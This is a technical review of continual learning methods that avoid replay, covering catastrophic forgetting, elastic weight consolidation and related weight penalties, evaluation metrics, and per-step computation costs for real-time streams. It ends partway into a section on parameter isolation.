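# Continual learning without replay: weight penalties, parameter isolation and the cost of real-time use

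## Forgetting, the three kinds of remedy, and what real-time learning demands

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives over time and changes, while keeping the abilities the model already had. Artificial neural networks do this badly. When a network that has learned one task is then trained only on data from another, it usually loses the first quickly and nearly completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that practitioners in industry tend to avoid the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, despite the expense.

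The severity of the forgetting surprised researchers. In 1986, Hinton and co-workers had speculated that the many small weight changes made while learning a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they don't. Simple networks forgot drastically after even a little training on a separate set of data, and far more than people do, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic".

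### Why new training overwrites old abilities

A model with two weights, u and v, can show how forgetting happens. Both weights start at 0. Task 1 has the loss (u + v − 2)², so any pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves it. Task 2 has the loss (u − 3)², which depends only on u. Gradient training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data. On task 1, it moves u and v together from 0 to 1, and the loss falls from 4 to 0. On task 2, it moves u from 1 to 3 and leaves v at 1, because v has no effect on that loss. This solves task 2 but raises the loss on task 1 to (3 + 1 − 2)² = 4, its value before any training.

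Yet the weights u = 3 and v = −1 solve both tasks. Training on the two losses together finds them, but training on task 2 alone does not, because its gradient contains no information about task 1. Much the same happens in networks with millions of weights. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity isn't what causes the forgetting.

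Freezing u and v after task 1 would fully preserve the model's performance on task 1 but prevent it from learning task 2. Retention is the share of earlier performance that remains after later training, and plasticity is the ability to learn new material. Most ways of raising one lower the other, a problem known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Full retention is not always the right goal, however. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that bring new kinds of input but leave the old answers correct from changes that alter the correct answer for inputs the model has already learned. In the second case, the model should forget the old answers.

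### Replay, penalties and isolation

Surveys such as the one in *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) sort the remedies into three families, though many methods mix them. Replay is the most common and the baseline for judging the other two. It approximates interleaved training by keeping a buffer of earlier examples. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) describes the basic loop. Each iteration takes a small batch of new data, draws another batch at random from the buffer, and makes a single gradient step on the two combined. The loss is the sum of the losses on the new and stored examples. In the two-weight model, training on that sum leads to u = 3, v = −1.

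The buffer has a fixed size, so the method needs a rule for choosing which examples to keep. A common one is reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full with M examples, the method keeps the n-th example of the stream with probability M/n and lets it replace a random stored one. The buffer is then always a uniform sample of the stream so far, and the rule works without knowing how long the stream will run. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) observes that a buffer holding everything would amount to joint training on all the data, but a much smaller buffer can be enough. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents on 900 million frames of experience and found that a buffer of 5 million, roughly one frame in 200, led to only slightly more forgetting than much larger ones.

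Replay can roughly double the computation in each training step. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), every step combines 128 new images with 128 stored ones. All 256 go through a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Replay also requires permission to keep the data, and *SPARS* (2026) describes replay as poorly suited to settings with strict memory and privacy limits. Some variants train a second network to generate imitation examples instead of storing real ones, but a decent generator is hard to train on complex data, and harder still when that data arrives in pieces.

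Penalty methods store no old examples. They keep an anchor, a copy of the old weights with an importance score for each, and add a term to the loss that grows as important weights move away from it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. In the two-weight model, u and v matter equally to task 1, so a simple penalty is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)². With this penalty added to task 2's loss, training ends at u = 2, v = 1, where each task has a loss of 1. This compromise is worse than replay's result because the penalty treats each weight separately and does not account for task 1 depending only on their sum. Other penalty methods penalize changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights, usually by comparing the outputs with those of a saved copy of the old model.

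Isolation methods give each task its own parameters. They may reserve part of an existing network, as PackNet does, or add new modules or small adapters. This prevents forgetting because training on a new task doesn't change the parameters reserved for earlier ones. In the toy model, task 2 would get a third weight, w, which training takes to 3 while u and v stay frozen, so task 1's loss stays at 0. But the system has to know which parameters to use for each input. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) says isolation remains hard to scale because a system can choose the wrong parameters at inference and can run out of capacity.

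### Three versions of the test

The difficulty of continual learning depends on what the model must predict at test time. Split MNIST, a standard benchmark, divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Suppose the test image is a 7.

| Setting | What the model must decide about the image |
|---|---|
| Task-incremental learning | It comes from the task with 6 and 7: which of those two is it? |
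| Domain-incremental learning | Is it even or odd? (Every task asks the same question.) |
| Class-incremental learning | Which of the ten digits is it? |

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task identity, which specifies the task each input belongs to. Isolation is then straightforward. Even a separate network for every task would prevent forgetting entirely, so the interesting problem is to achieve better accuracy or use fewer resources than that. In domain-incremental learning, the model doesn't receive the task identity but can answer without it. Class-incremental learning is the hardest of the three because the model must distinguish classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, that it may never have seen during the same stretch of training.

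We can therefore infer little about one setting from results in another. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives the extreme case, in which each task contains a single class, so giving the model the task identity also gives it the answer.

A task boundary is the point where one task's data ends and the next task's begins, and it can be sharp or gradual in any of the three settings. Many methods perform some steps at the boundary, such as saving a new copy of the model, and it isn't obvious when they should do this if the data drifts slowly.

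### Measuring what a model keeps

The standard record is a table of test accuracies, with one row for each point in training and one column for each task. Here is an invented example for three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75. It can't alone distinguish forgetting from failing to learn, because a model that scores 0 on an old task and 1 on a new one has the same average as one that scores 1 on the old task and 0 on the new.

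Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting on a task as the model's best accuracy on that task before the latest round of training, minus its accuracy now. For task 1 that is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and for task 2 it is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, which averages to 0.20. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines backward transfer as the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over those tasks. This gives −0.20 and −0.10, an average of −0.15. The averages differ in size because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.80 to 0.90, and the later loss of that gain is included in forgetting but not in backward transfer.

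Forgetting and transfer also depend on circumstances unrelated to a method's merit, such as the order of the tasks (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*).

Experiments on continuous streams often report average online accuracy instead. The model predicts each new batch before training on it, and the score is the average accuracy of those predictions. This rewards quick adaptation but tests retention only to the extent that old material reappears, so a method can score well and still forget a lot.

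### Five costs that often go under one name

"Computational cost" can mean several things in this literature. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021), for example, measures it as the total running time of training and testing. That is a fair summary for a user who pays by the hour, but it can't show where a method would fail on a live stream.

A method must repeat its training-step computation for every batch. For replay, this is mostly the forward and backward passes over stored examples. If each step takes longer than the time available, the method falls permanently behind the incoming data.

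Methods that do extra work at task boundaries need bursts of computation. The original version of EWC makes an additional pass over each task's data when the task ends. This pass computes the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight and serves as the importance score. A system with quiet periods may easily fit the pass into one of them. Chaudhry and colleagues removed the extra pass by keeping a running average of the scores during ordinary training.

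During training, methods use memory to store a buffer, an anchor, or a second copy of the model. For a network of 10 million weights at four bytes each, an anchor takes 80 megabytes, half for the old weights and half for the scores. The same space would hold about 26,000 uncompressed colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so avoiding a buffer does not by itself save memory. With large images and a small network, the buffer takes more memory than the anchor.

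Some methods need more storage with each new task, which is a different problem from needing a large but fixed amount. The original EWC keeps separate importance scores for every task, which take up 800 megabytes after twenty tasks on that same network. The running-average version keeps two sets of values regardless of the number of tasks. Storage also grows for isolation methods that add parameters for each task, while a replay buffer can stay the same size indefinitely.

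Finally, the methods differ in how much computation the finished model needs at inference, when it makes predictions. Replay and weight penalties leave the network's structure unchanged, so they add no computation at this stage. An isolation method that has to identify the task itself may need to run an input through several sets of parameters.

The application determines which of these matter. *Continual Learning* (2023) distinguishes hard limits set by the environment, such as a small device's memory, from quantities we only want to keep low. In real-time learning, the time between batches becomes a hard limit.

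### A stream that does not wait

"Online" continual learning usually means only that the model sees each example once. Training on that example can take any amount of time, and most experiments pause the data until training catches up. In real-time learning, as Ghunaim and colleagues define it, new inputs keep arriving whether or not training has finished, and the latest completed version of the model makes the predictions for them.

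Their example is a social network that receives 350,000 posts a minute and screens each for misinformation and hate speech. If a method takes ten minutes to train on one minute's posts, about 3.1 million more arrive in the meantime, and an out-of-date model screens them all. The answers still arrive on time, but they are based on old data, which does little harm when the stream is stable and a lot when it changes quickly.

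Ghunaim and colleagues measure this by dividing each method's training computation by that of simple replay, which they treat as a baseline that just keeps up with the stream. The result is the method's relative complexity. A method with a relative complexity of 3 finishes one update every three steps and skips two batches out of three.

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) bases the definition on hardware instead. If a device can spend P operations per second on training, and batches of b examples arrive from a stream of r examples per second, then Pb/r operations are available per batch. The ratio ρ is the number of operations the method needs per batch divided by the number available. At ρ ≤ 1 the method keeps pace. Above 1 it skips ρ − 1 batches per update on average, since queuing them would build a backlog that eventually overflows any fixed memory. For example, if a device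 offers 10 trillion operations per second and 1,000 images arrive each second in batches of 100, then 1 trillion operations are available per batch, and a method that needs 3 trillion has ρ = 3. The same method would keep up on a device three times as fast, or with a stream one-third as fast. A method's relative complexity therefore doesn't determine whether it is usable in real time, because the same method can keep up on one system and fall behind on another.

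Both definitions assume that the correct label arrives right after each prediction, which is often untrue. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes an accelerator in which an alarm from a fault-prediction model makes the system abort the beam. Afterwards it is hard to know whether the alarm was false, and more computation can't supply the missing label.

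### The claim about computation

Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 approaches in *Online Continual Learning* and found that 62 used replay. They suggest that replay may dominate because penalty and isolation methods scale poorly and require a lot of computation. The count is solid, but this explanation, though common, is a conjecture. The same review reports that penalty methods often fail to prevent forgetting in online settings with long sequences of tasks, which would lead researchers to avoid them even if they required little computation.

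The accelerator review, from the same year, nearly takes the opposite view. It warns that replay may need too much memory or computation for low-latency work, and its selection guide marks penalty methods, but not replay or isolation, as suitable for low latency. But it too notes that penalties can add computational overhead.

Some early timings support the common view. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato timed training on a sequence of twenty digit-recognition tasks. A plain network took 11 seconds of processor time; their own method, which uses stored examples to constrain each update, took 77; and EWC took 179. But these totals combine the time spent on each step with the work at task boundaries. The batches also held only ten examples, and since a weight penalty takes the same time to compute whatever the batch size, small batches make it look slower.

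The claim to test is that computation keeps replay-free methods out of real-time use. For this to be true, these methods must need more computation per training step than replay does on the same stream. They must also fail because of the updates they miss as a result, rather than because of low accuracy, a missing task identity or the lack of a clear task boundary.

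## Penalising changes to important weights

A penalty method needs a rule for which weights to protect and how strongly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC's rule from probability theory. Most later penalty methods change one step of that derivation. The steps are approximations that reduce the computation EWC needs but also cause many of its failures.

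### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now has to learn task B from data D_B. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights, θ. A Bayesian learner instead gives every possible setting a probability and updates those probabilities as data arrives. By Bayes' rule,

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, which ordinary training already computes. The second is the posterior from task A, the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. This posterior acts as the prior for task B and contains everything that A's data can contribute, so a learner that could store it exactly could delete the old data without forgetting anything.

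For a network with millions of weights the exact posterior is far too complicated to store. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian bell curve, using a technique called the Laplace approximation. Training on task A ended at weights θ*, where the posterior has a peak. The slope at a peak is zero, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion around θ* is the quadratic one:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant.

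H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or 100 trillion entries for a network of 10 million weights, so two more approximations are needed.

The first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the condition for this: if the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is roughly the number of training examples times the Fisher. The second approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which leaves one score per weight:

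F_i is the average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² over inputs x from the old data and labels y drawn from the model's own predictions.

EWC then swaps the number of examples for an adjustable strength, λ. Training on task B minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull the weights back to their old values, θ*, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more for task A. They expect a good solution for task B to exist near θ* because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well.

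### Two weights, with numbers

Suppose task A has the loss 4(u − 1)² + 0.16(v − 1)². Training on it ends at u = 1, v = 1, where the second derivatives are 8 for u and 0.32 for v. These serve as the Fisher scores. Task B has the loss (u + v − 5)², which is minimised by any weights that add up to 5. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 4(u − 1)² + 0.16(v − 1)².

| Training on task B | u | v | Loss on A | Loss on B |
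|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.36 | 0 |
| Equal penalty, 4(u − 1)² + 4(v − 1)² | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 4 |
| EWC | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

The equal penalty protects task A exactly as well as EWC does, but its loss on task B is 25 times as high because it needlessly holds v in place. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network trained on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels of every image shuffled in a different fixed order. An equal penalty preserved the first task but left little room for the second, while with EWC the network learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits and confirmed that EWC forgets much less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

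In this example, the penalty equals task A's loss, so EWC ends exactly where training on both tasks together would. They are equal only because u and v don't interact in task A. In the earlier two-weight model, the weights do interact, and all four entries of the Hessian are 2. A penalty using the full matrix would equal the first task's loss and lead training to the perfect solution. The diagonal leaves out the interaction, so training with that penalty stopped at a compromise.

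The error from keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix depends on the model. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The diagonal had a relative error near 1, about the same as replacing the full matrix with zeros. They could approximate this model's matrix better with the same resources, because the gradients of different examples nearly all point along one line and a single vector captures most of the matrix. The gradients in other kinds of network may not align this way.

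Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on an agent trained on ten Atari games in turn. Each game played at human level or better scored 1, for a maximum total of 10. Without the penalty, the total never reached 1. With it, the agent learned to play several games. The comparison shows the penalty's effect, but the agent combined all three families of methods. It also replayed recent experience within each game, kept a few parameters specific to each game, and used a separate model to recognize which game it was playing.

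### One penalty for any number of tasks

When a third task arrives, the network has two old tasks to protect. The obvious approach is to add a second penalty, then a third, and so on, but a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. For a single weight,

3(θ − 1)² + (θ − 5)² = 4(θ − 2)² + 12.

The stiffnesses add up (3 + 1 = 4), and the new centre is the average of the old centres, weighted by stiffness ((3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2). The constant 12 has no effect on training. So two numbers per weight, a total stiffness and a centre, can replace the penalties from any number of tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention this briefly, but many implementations have kept a separate penalty for every task, which is largely why EWC is known for needing more storage as tasks are added.

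Huszár found a different problem with the separate penalties. Suppose task A has the loss θ² and task B has the loss (θ − 2)². Training on A ends at θ = 0, and training on B with A's penalty ends at θ = 1. This is the best compromise, since the two losses add up to 2(θ − 1)² + 2, so the penalty for the third task should be centred on 1. The original EWC instead adds a penalty for A centred on 0 to a penalty for B centred on 1, and their sum is centred on ½. Task A counts twice, because it had already influenced where training on B ended. Huszár proposed a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher scores of all earlier tasks added together. This also requires storing two vectors.

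Huszár conceded that a well-chosen λ for each task could hide the bias in practice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018, describing the original penalty as "empirically valid" in their title. Their reply is cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022).

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned Huszár's version into what they call online EWC. It also centres the penalty on the latest weights, but shrinks the old scores a little before adding each new set:

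new total = γ × old total + F for the latest task, with γ below 1.

This makes the network forget its oldest tasks gradually, which frees capacity for new ones. With γ = 0.95, the first task's scores have about 8% of their original influence after fifty tasks. Online EWC needs a signal when a task ends, but it doesn't need the task's identity. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's scores to a common size, since otherwise a task on which the model gives one output a very high probability could get far more protection than the rest.

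They tested it on fifty alphabets of handwritten characters, learned one after another.

| Method | Average accuracy, one pass through the alphabets | After five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11,100,000 |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| A separate model for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5,680,000 |

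Online EWC matched or slightly beat original EWC with a twenty-fifth of the storage. The single-pass difference is small compared with the variation between task orders, but there is no sign that the original's separate penalties justified the extra memory. They did help in one experiment, on five shuffled-digit tasks with a deliberately tiny network, where the original kept higher accuracy on the first task while online EWC favoured recent ones.

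Both versions can also make a network too rigid. On Atari games, networks with either penalty reached only 49–57% of a fresh network's score on a new game. With plain training, networks that had learned the same earlier games reached 98–125%. This loss of plasticity does not come from limited computation, so a faster processor would not reduce it.

### Other ways to score a weight

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, notes that the main penalty methods all use the same kind of loss, in which each weight's squared distance from its old value is multiplied by a stiffness for that weight. The methods differ in how they obtain the stiffness.

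Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, compute it during ordinary training. When a weight takes a small step, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the step. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) keeps a running total of this product for each weight, with the sign reversed, as an estimate of how much that weight has lowered the loss. When the task ends, it divides the total ω_i by the squared distance the weight has travelled:

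Ω_i = ω_i / ((Δθ_i)² + ξ),

where the small constant ξ prevents division by zero. SI adds this score to those from earlier tasks. If a total comes out negative, the implementation in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) sets it to zero.

The example above shows why this is reasonable. Suppose training on task A starts at u = 0, v = 0 and takes very small steps to u = 1, v = 1. Moving u lowers the loss by 4, and moving v lowers it by 0.16. Each weight moves a distance of 1, so the scores are 4 and 0.16, and SI gives the same penalty as EWC without an extra pass over the data.

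SI still updates its scores and reference weights when a task ends. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a variant that recomputes the scores after every update, for a robot that learns from a person's movements with no marked task boundaries. Without those boundaries, the variant has no natural moment to save new reference weights, so the penalty always pulls the model towards the weights it had at the start of the session.

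Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, object that SI underrates weights in a pretrained network that are already useful and therefore hardly move. Their method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), ignores the loss and measures how much the network's output responds to each weight:

Ω_i = the average over inputs x of |∂ ‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ_i|,

where ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Collapsing the outputs into one number means that each example takes a single backward pass, however many classes there are. MAS also needs no labels, so a deployed system can update the scores from whatever it sees. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, which could protect what matters for its own view and let the rest go.

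RWalk, from Chaudhry and colleagues, combines the running-average version of the Fisher with a score like SI's. This score measures the fall in the loss relative to the change in the model's predicted probabilities, whereas SI uses the distance the weight has moved.

Benzing found that SI and MAS both come close to the square root of the Fisher, though the methods seem to define a weight's importance differently. For SI, this happens because it uses the same batch of data for the gradient and for the step. If the batch gradient is g + σ, the true gradient plus noise, and the step is proportional to it, their product contains σ², which is never negative and so doesn't average out. In Benzing's digit experiments, this bias was five to six times larger than the quantity SI is supposed to measure. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients.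 This brings SI's total close to the square root of that average, and the average is a rough estimate of the Fisher.

Benzing then tested whether SI's accuracy depended on the bias. On six image-recognition tasks with known task identity, ordinary SI reached 74.4% accuracy, a version with the bias removed reached 72.5%, and a version that measured only the bias reached 75.1%. So SI seems to work for a reason other than the one that motivated it. The argument for MAS is simpler. Its score is close to the average absolute gradient, which for noisy gradients is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher, the average squared gradient. The measured correlation was about 0.9 on shuffled digits and nearly 1 on the image tasks.

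Taking a square root evens out the protection. Fisher scores of 8 and 0.32 differ by a factor of 25, but their square roots differ by a factor of 5. In Benzing's tests this made little difference, with EWC at 73.1% and MAS at 73.7%. The finding is still useful because Adam already keeps the running average in memory, so Benzing could use its square root as the importance score with almost no extra computation. With large batches of 2,048 examples, which give SI less noise to pick up, SI fell to 70.0% while this replacement stayed at 74.4%.

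### Penalising changed outputs

The method in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) lets the weights move freely and penalises changes in what the network predicts. Before training on a new task, it runs the new images through the old network and records the outputs for the old tasks. During training, a second loss term keeps the network's outputs for those tasks close to the recorded ones. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A setting called the temperature softens the recorded probabilities so that the small ones also carry information. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses a temperature of 2, weights the imitation and new-task losses equally, and extends the method to long sequences by applying the imitation loss to every earlier task.

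The method's weakness is that it uses the old network's outputs only on new inputs. As *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out, these inputs may be a poor sample of the old tasks, and the method helps most when old and new images look alike. If a network has learned to read Greek letters and is then trained on photographs of cars, its outputs on the photographs reveal little about how it reads Greek. In the fifty-alphabet experiment, Schwarz and colleagues found that the method preserved the first alphabet very well for about five tasks and then struggled. It averaged 62.1% after one pass, against 67.3% for EWC.

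### How to compute the Fisher

The Fisher is defined using an average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't describe how they computed it and released no official code, so other researchers have computed it in different ways. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five of these versions on digits and on small colour photographs. Each benchmark had five tasks of two classes, with the task identity given at test time. The table shows final accuracy and total training time, averaged over 30 runs, with the best λ for each version.

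| Version | What it squares | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 85.4%, 53 s | 69.5%, 627 s |
| Exact | A gradient for every possible class of every example, weighted by the class's predicted probability | 99.1%, 121 s | 84.9%, 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, for 500 random examples per task | 98.9%, 58 s | 84.6%, 668 s |
| Sampled | One gradient per example, for a label drawn from the predictions | 99.1%, 101 s | 83.8%, 817 s |
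| Empirical | One gradient per example, for the true label | 99.1%, 100 s | 83.3%, 817 s |
| Batched | The combined gradient of 128 examples, for their true labels | 99.1%, 58 s | 83.4%, 667 s |

The exact version on 500 examples offers the best trade-off between time and performance. It takes about as long as the crude batched version and comes within half a point of the full calculation on both benchmarks. Together, the Fisher calculation and the penalty add 9% to the training time on digits and 7% on photographs, compared with training without a penalty.

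The accuracy differences are less certain than van de Ven's summary suggests. On photographs, the exact Fisher beats the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, about 1.6 times the standard error if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. But there is good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label, for which the gradient at the model's output is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The exact Fisher averages over both labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. The wrong label has a probability of only 0.01 but a squared gradient of about 0.98, so the average is 0.0099, or 99 times as large. The empirical Fisher therefore gives very little protection to what the model has learned best.

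Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, address this problem by reversing the sign of the model's raw outputs when computing the importance scores. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. They tested the change in the harder class-incremental setting, without stored examples. On 100 classes of small photographs split into five equal tasks, it raised EWC's final accuracy from 17.8% to 46.9%. MAS reached 29.5%, and Liu and Chang argue that it needlessly protects weights behind large negative outputs, which hardly affect the predictions. The methods therefore differ much more in this setting than in Benzing's tests, where they were nearly equal. With twenty tasks instead of five, the modified EWC's accuracy fell to 18.0%.

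Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, instead divides out the size of each example's output gradient, so that well-learned and badly learned examples count about equally. This also limits the influence of bad data. In a small test with 5% of the labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after the correction. With λ chosen on separate validation data, the correction raised accuracy by a modest 2.0 points on a 200-class image benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) and made no clear difference on a sequence of language tasks. No single repair has proved best on every task. In Wiest's broader comparison, Liu and Chang's sign reversal did worse than ordinary EWC on the same image benchmark (56.9% against 59.8%) but much better on an image-segmentation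 task.

EWC scores in other papers probably come most often from the batched version, because the popular software libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both use it. This version combines gradients before squaring them, so gradients of +3 and −3 cancel out, whereas squared separately they would contribute 9 each. On digits, its best λ was orders of magnitude larger than the best λ for the exact version. A researcher who copies λ from one paper into code that computes the Fisher differently may get almost no protection, or so much that the network can't learn. Too large a λ can also make training unstable. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, once ηλF_i exceeds 2, the penalty alone makes a weight overshoot its old value by more at each step.

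Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, so some of the large gain they report over EWC may reflect a weak baseline. Published EWC scores are best read as lower limits on the method's performance. It isn't known how much they understate it, and when van de Ven compared versions of EWC, tuning λ for each, the results differed by less than two points.

### Counting the operations

The penalty adds λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i) to the gradient of each weight. Computing this term takes one subtraction and two multiplications, and adding it to the ordinary gradient takes one addition, so the penalty takes four operations per weight, whatever the batch size.

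The ordinary gradient does depend on the batch. In a dense network, where each weight connects one unit to another, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each example. The backward pass does twice as many operations, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to find the weight's gradient. That makes six operations per weight per example.

For a network of 10 million weights and a batch of 32, the ordinary passes take 6 × 10 million × 32 = 1.92 billion operations. The penalty takes 4 × 10 million = 40 million. Replay with 32 stored examples takes another 1.92 billion, 48 times as much as the penalty. With a batch of one, the ordinary passes take only 60 million operations, while the penalty still takes 40 million.

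| Extra operations per step, 10 million weights | Batch of 32 | Batch of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, one combined penalty | 40 million (2%) | 40 million (67%) |
| SI, penalty and running scores | 70 million (4%) | 70 million (117%) |
| Learning without Forgetting | 640 million (33%) | 20 million (33%) |
| Replay of as many stored examples as new ones | 1,920 million (100%) | 60 million (100%) |

The SI row includes three more operations per weight, which find each step, multiply it by the gradient and add the result to the running total. As *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) notes, the values needed for this calculation are already available during ordinary training. Learning without Forgetting needs one forward pass through the old network for each new example, which takes two operations per weight. The count leaves out the optimizer's update, which every method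 performs once per step.

At ordinary batch sizes, then, penalties require far less computation than replay, contrary to the claim that they require more. If simple replay has a relative complexity of 1, EWC has 0.51 with a batch of 32. With a batch of one, EWC rises to 0.83 and SI reaches 1.08. Here, a weight penalty can require more computation than replay only when the system updates after every example, and then only slightly more. Convolutional networks use each weight at many positions in an image, and language models use each weight for every token, so the penalty is a smaller share of their computation even with one example at a time. Using a separate λ for each layer, as some later variants do, hardly changes the total.

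Keeping a separate penalty for every task more than doubles the computation per step by the twentieth task. The nineteen penalties then take 76 operations per weight at each step, while the ordinary passes take 60 with batches of ten. The slow EWC timings from 2017, measured with twenty tasks and batches of ten, are consistent with this. Combining the penalties into one avoids the slowdown without changing the result.

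Operation counts also don't translate directly into running time. Once a processor has loaded a weight from memory, it can reuse it for many examples, but the penalty loads three values per weight for only four operations. On van de Ven's digit benchmark, with batches of 128, the penalty should add about 0.5% to the time for each step, going by the operation count. The measured total increase was 9% for the 500-example version. Part of the gap comes from the Fisher calculation, which handled examples one at a time and so used the graphics processor inefficiently. The increase is still far smaller than the one from doubling the batch.

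The Fisher pass runs all at once at the end of each task. For a task with 10,000 examples, the sampled or empirical version takes at least 6 × 10 million × 10,000 = 600 billion operations on the same network, as much as 313 ordinary training steps with a batch of 32. The exact version with ten classes needs ten backward passes per example and takes seven times as long. With only 500 examples, the exact version takes about 109 steps and the empirical version about 16. If a device can only just keep up with its stream, it will miss as many batches as the pass takes steps at every task boundary, unless the stream pauses. The pass also needs some of the old task's examples, so a system that deletes each example after one use has to keep a few hundred until the task ends. SI and the running-average Fisher avoid both problems by spreading the work over ordinary steps.

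EWC's anchor adds two values per weight to memory. Training with Adam already requires four: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. EWC therefore raises the total by half, regardless of the number of tasks. SI needs a third extra value for its running total. For a language model with 9 billion weights, EWC's two values take 72 gigabytes at four bytes each.

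## Giving each task its own parameters

Parameter isolation prevents later training from changing the weights used for earlier tasks, whereas a penalty only discourages such changes. If later training changes none of the parameters that determine task 1's output, the network computes the same function for that task as before, so there is no forgetting on task 1, however many tasks follow.

The frozen set has to include everything that affects the output. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using running averages of recent data. Those averages drift during training on a new task even if every weight stays fixed, so *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) freezes them, along with the biases, after the first task.

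The guarantee holds only if parameters are available for each new task and the system can select the right ones for each input.

### A new network for each task

The most literal design comes from Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*. Every task gets a complete new network, called a column, and all earlier columns stay frozen. The new column also receives signals from the old ones through lateral connections. Layer i of column k computes

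h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j) ),

where h is a layer's output, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the lateral weights from column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Training on task k changes only that column's W and U. Signals flow from old columns to new ones and never back, so nothing the new column learns can reach an old task's output.

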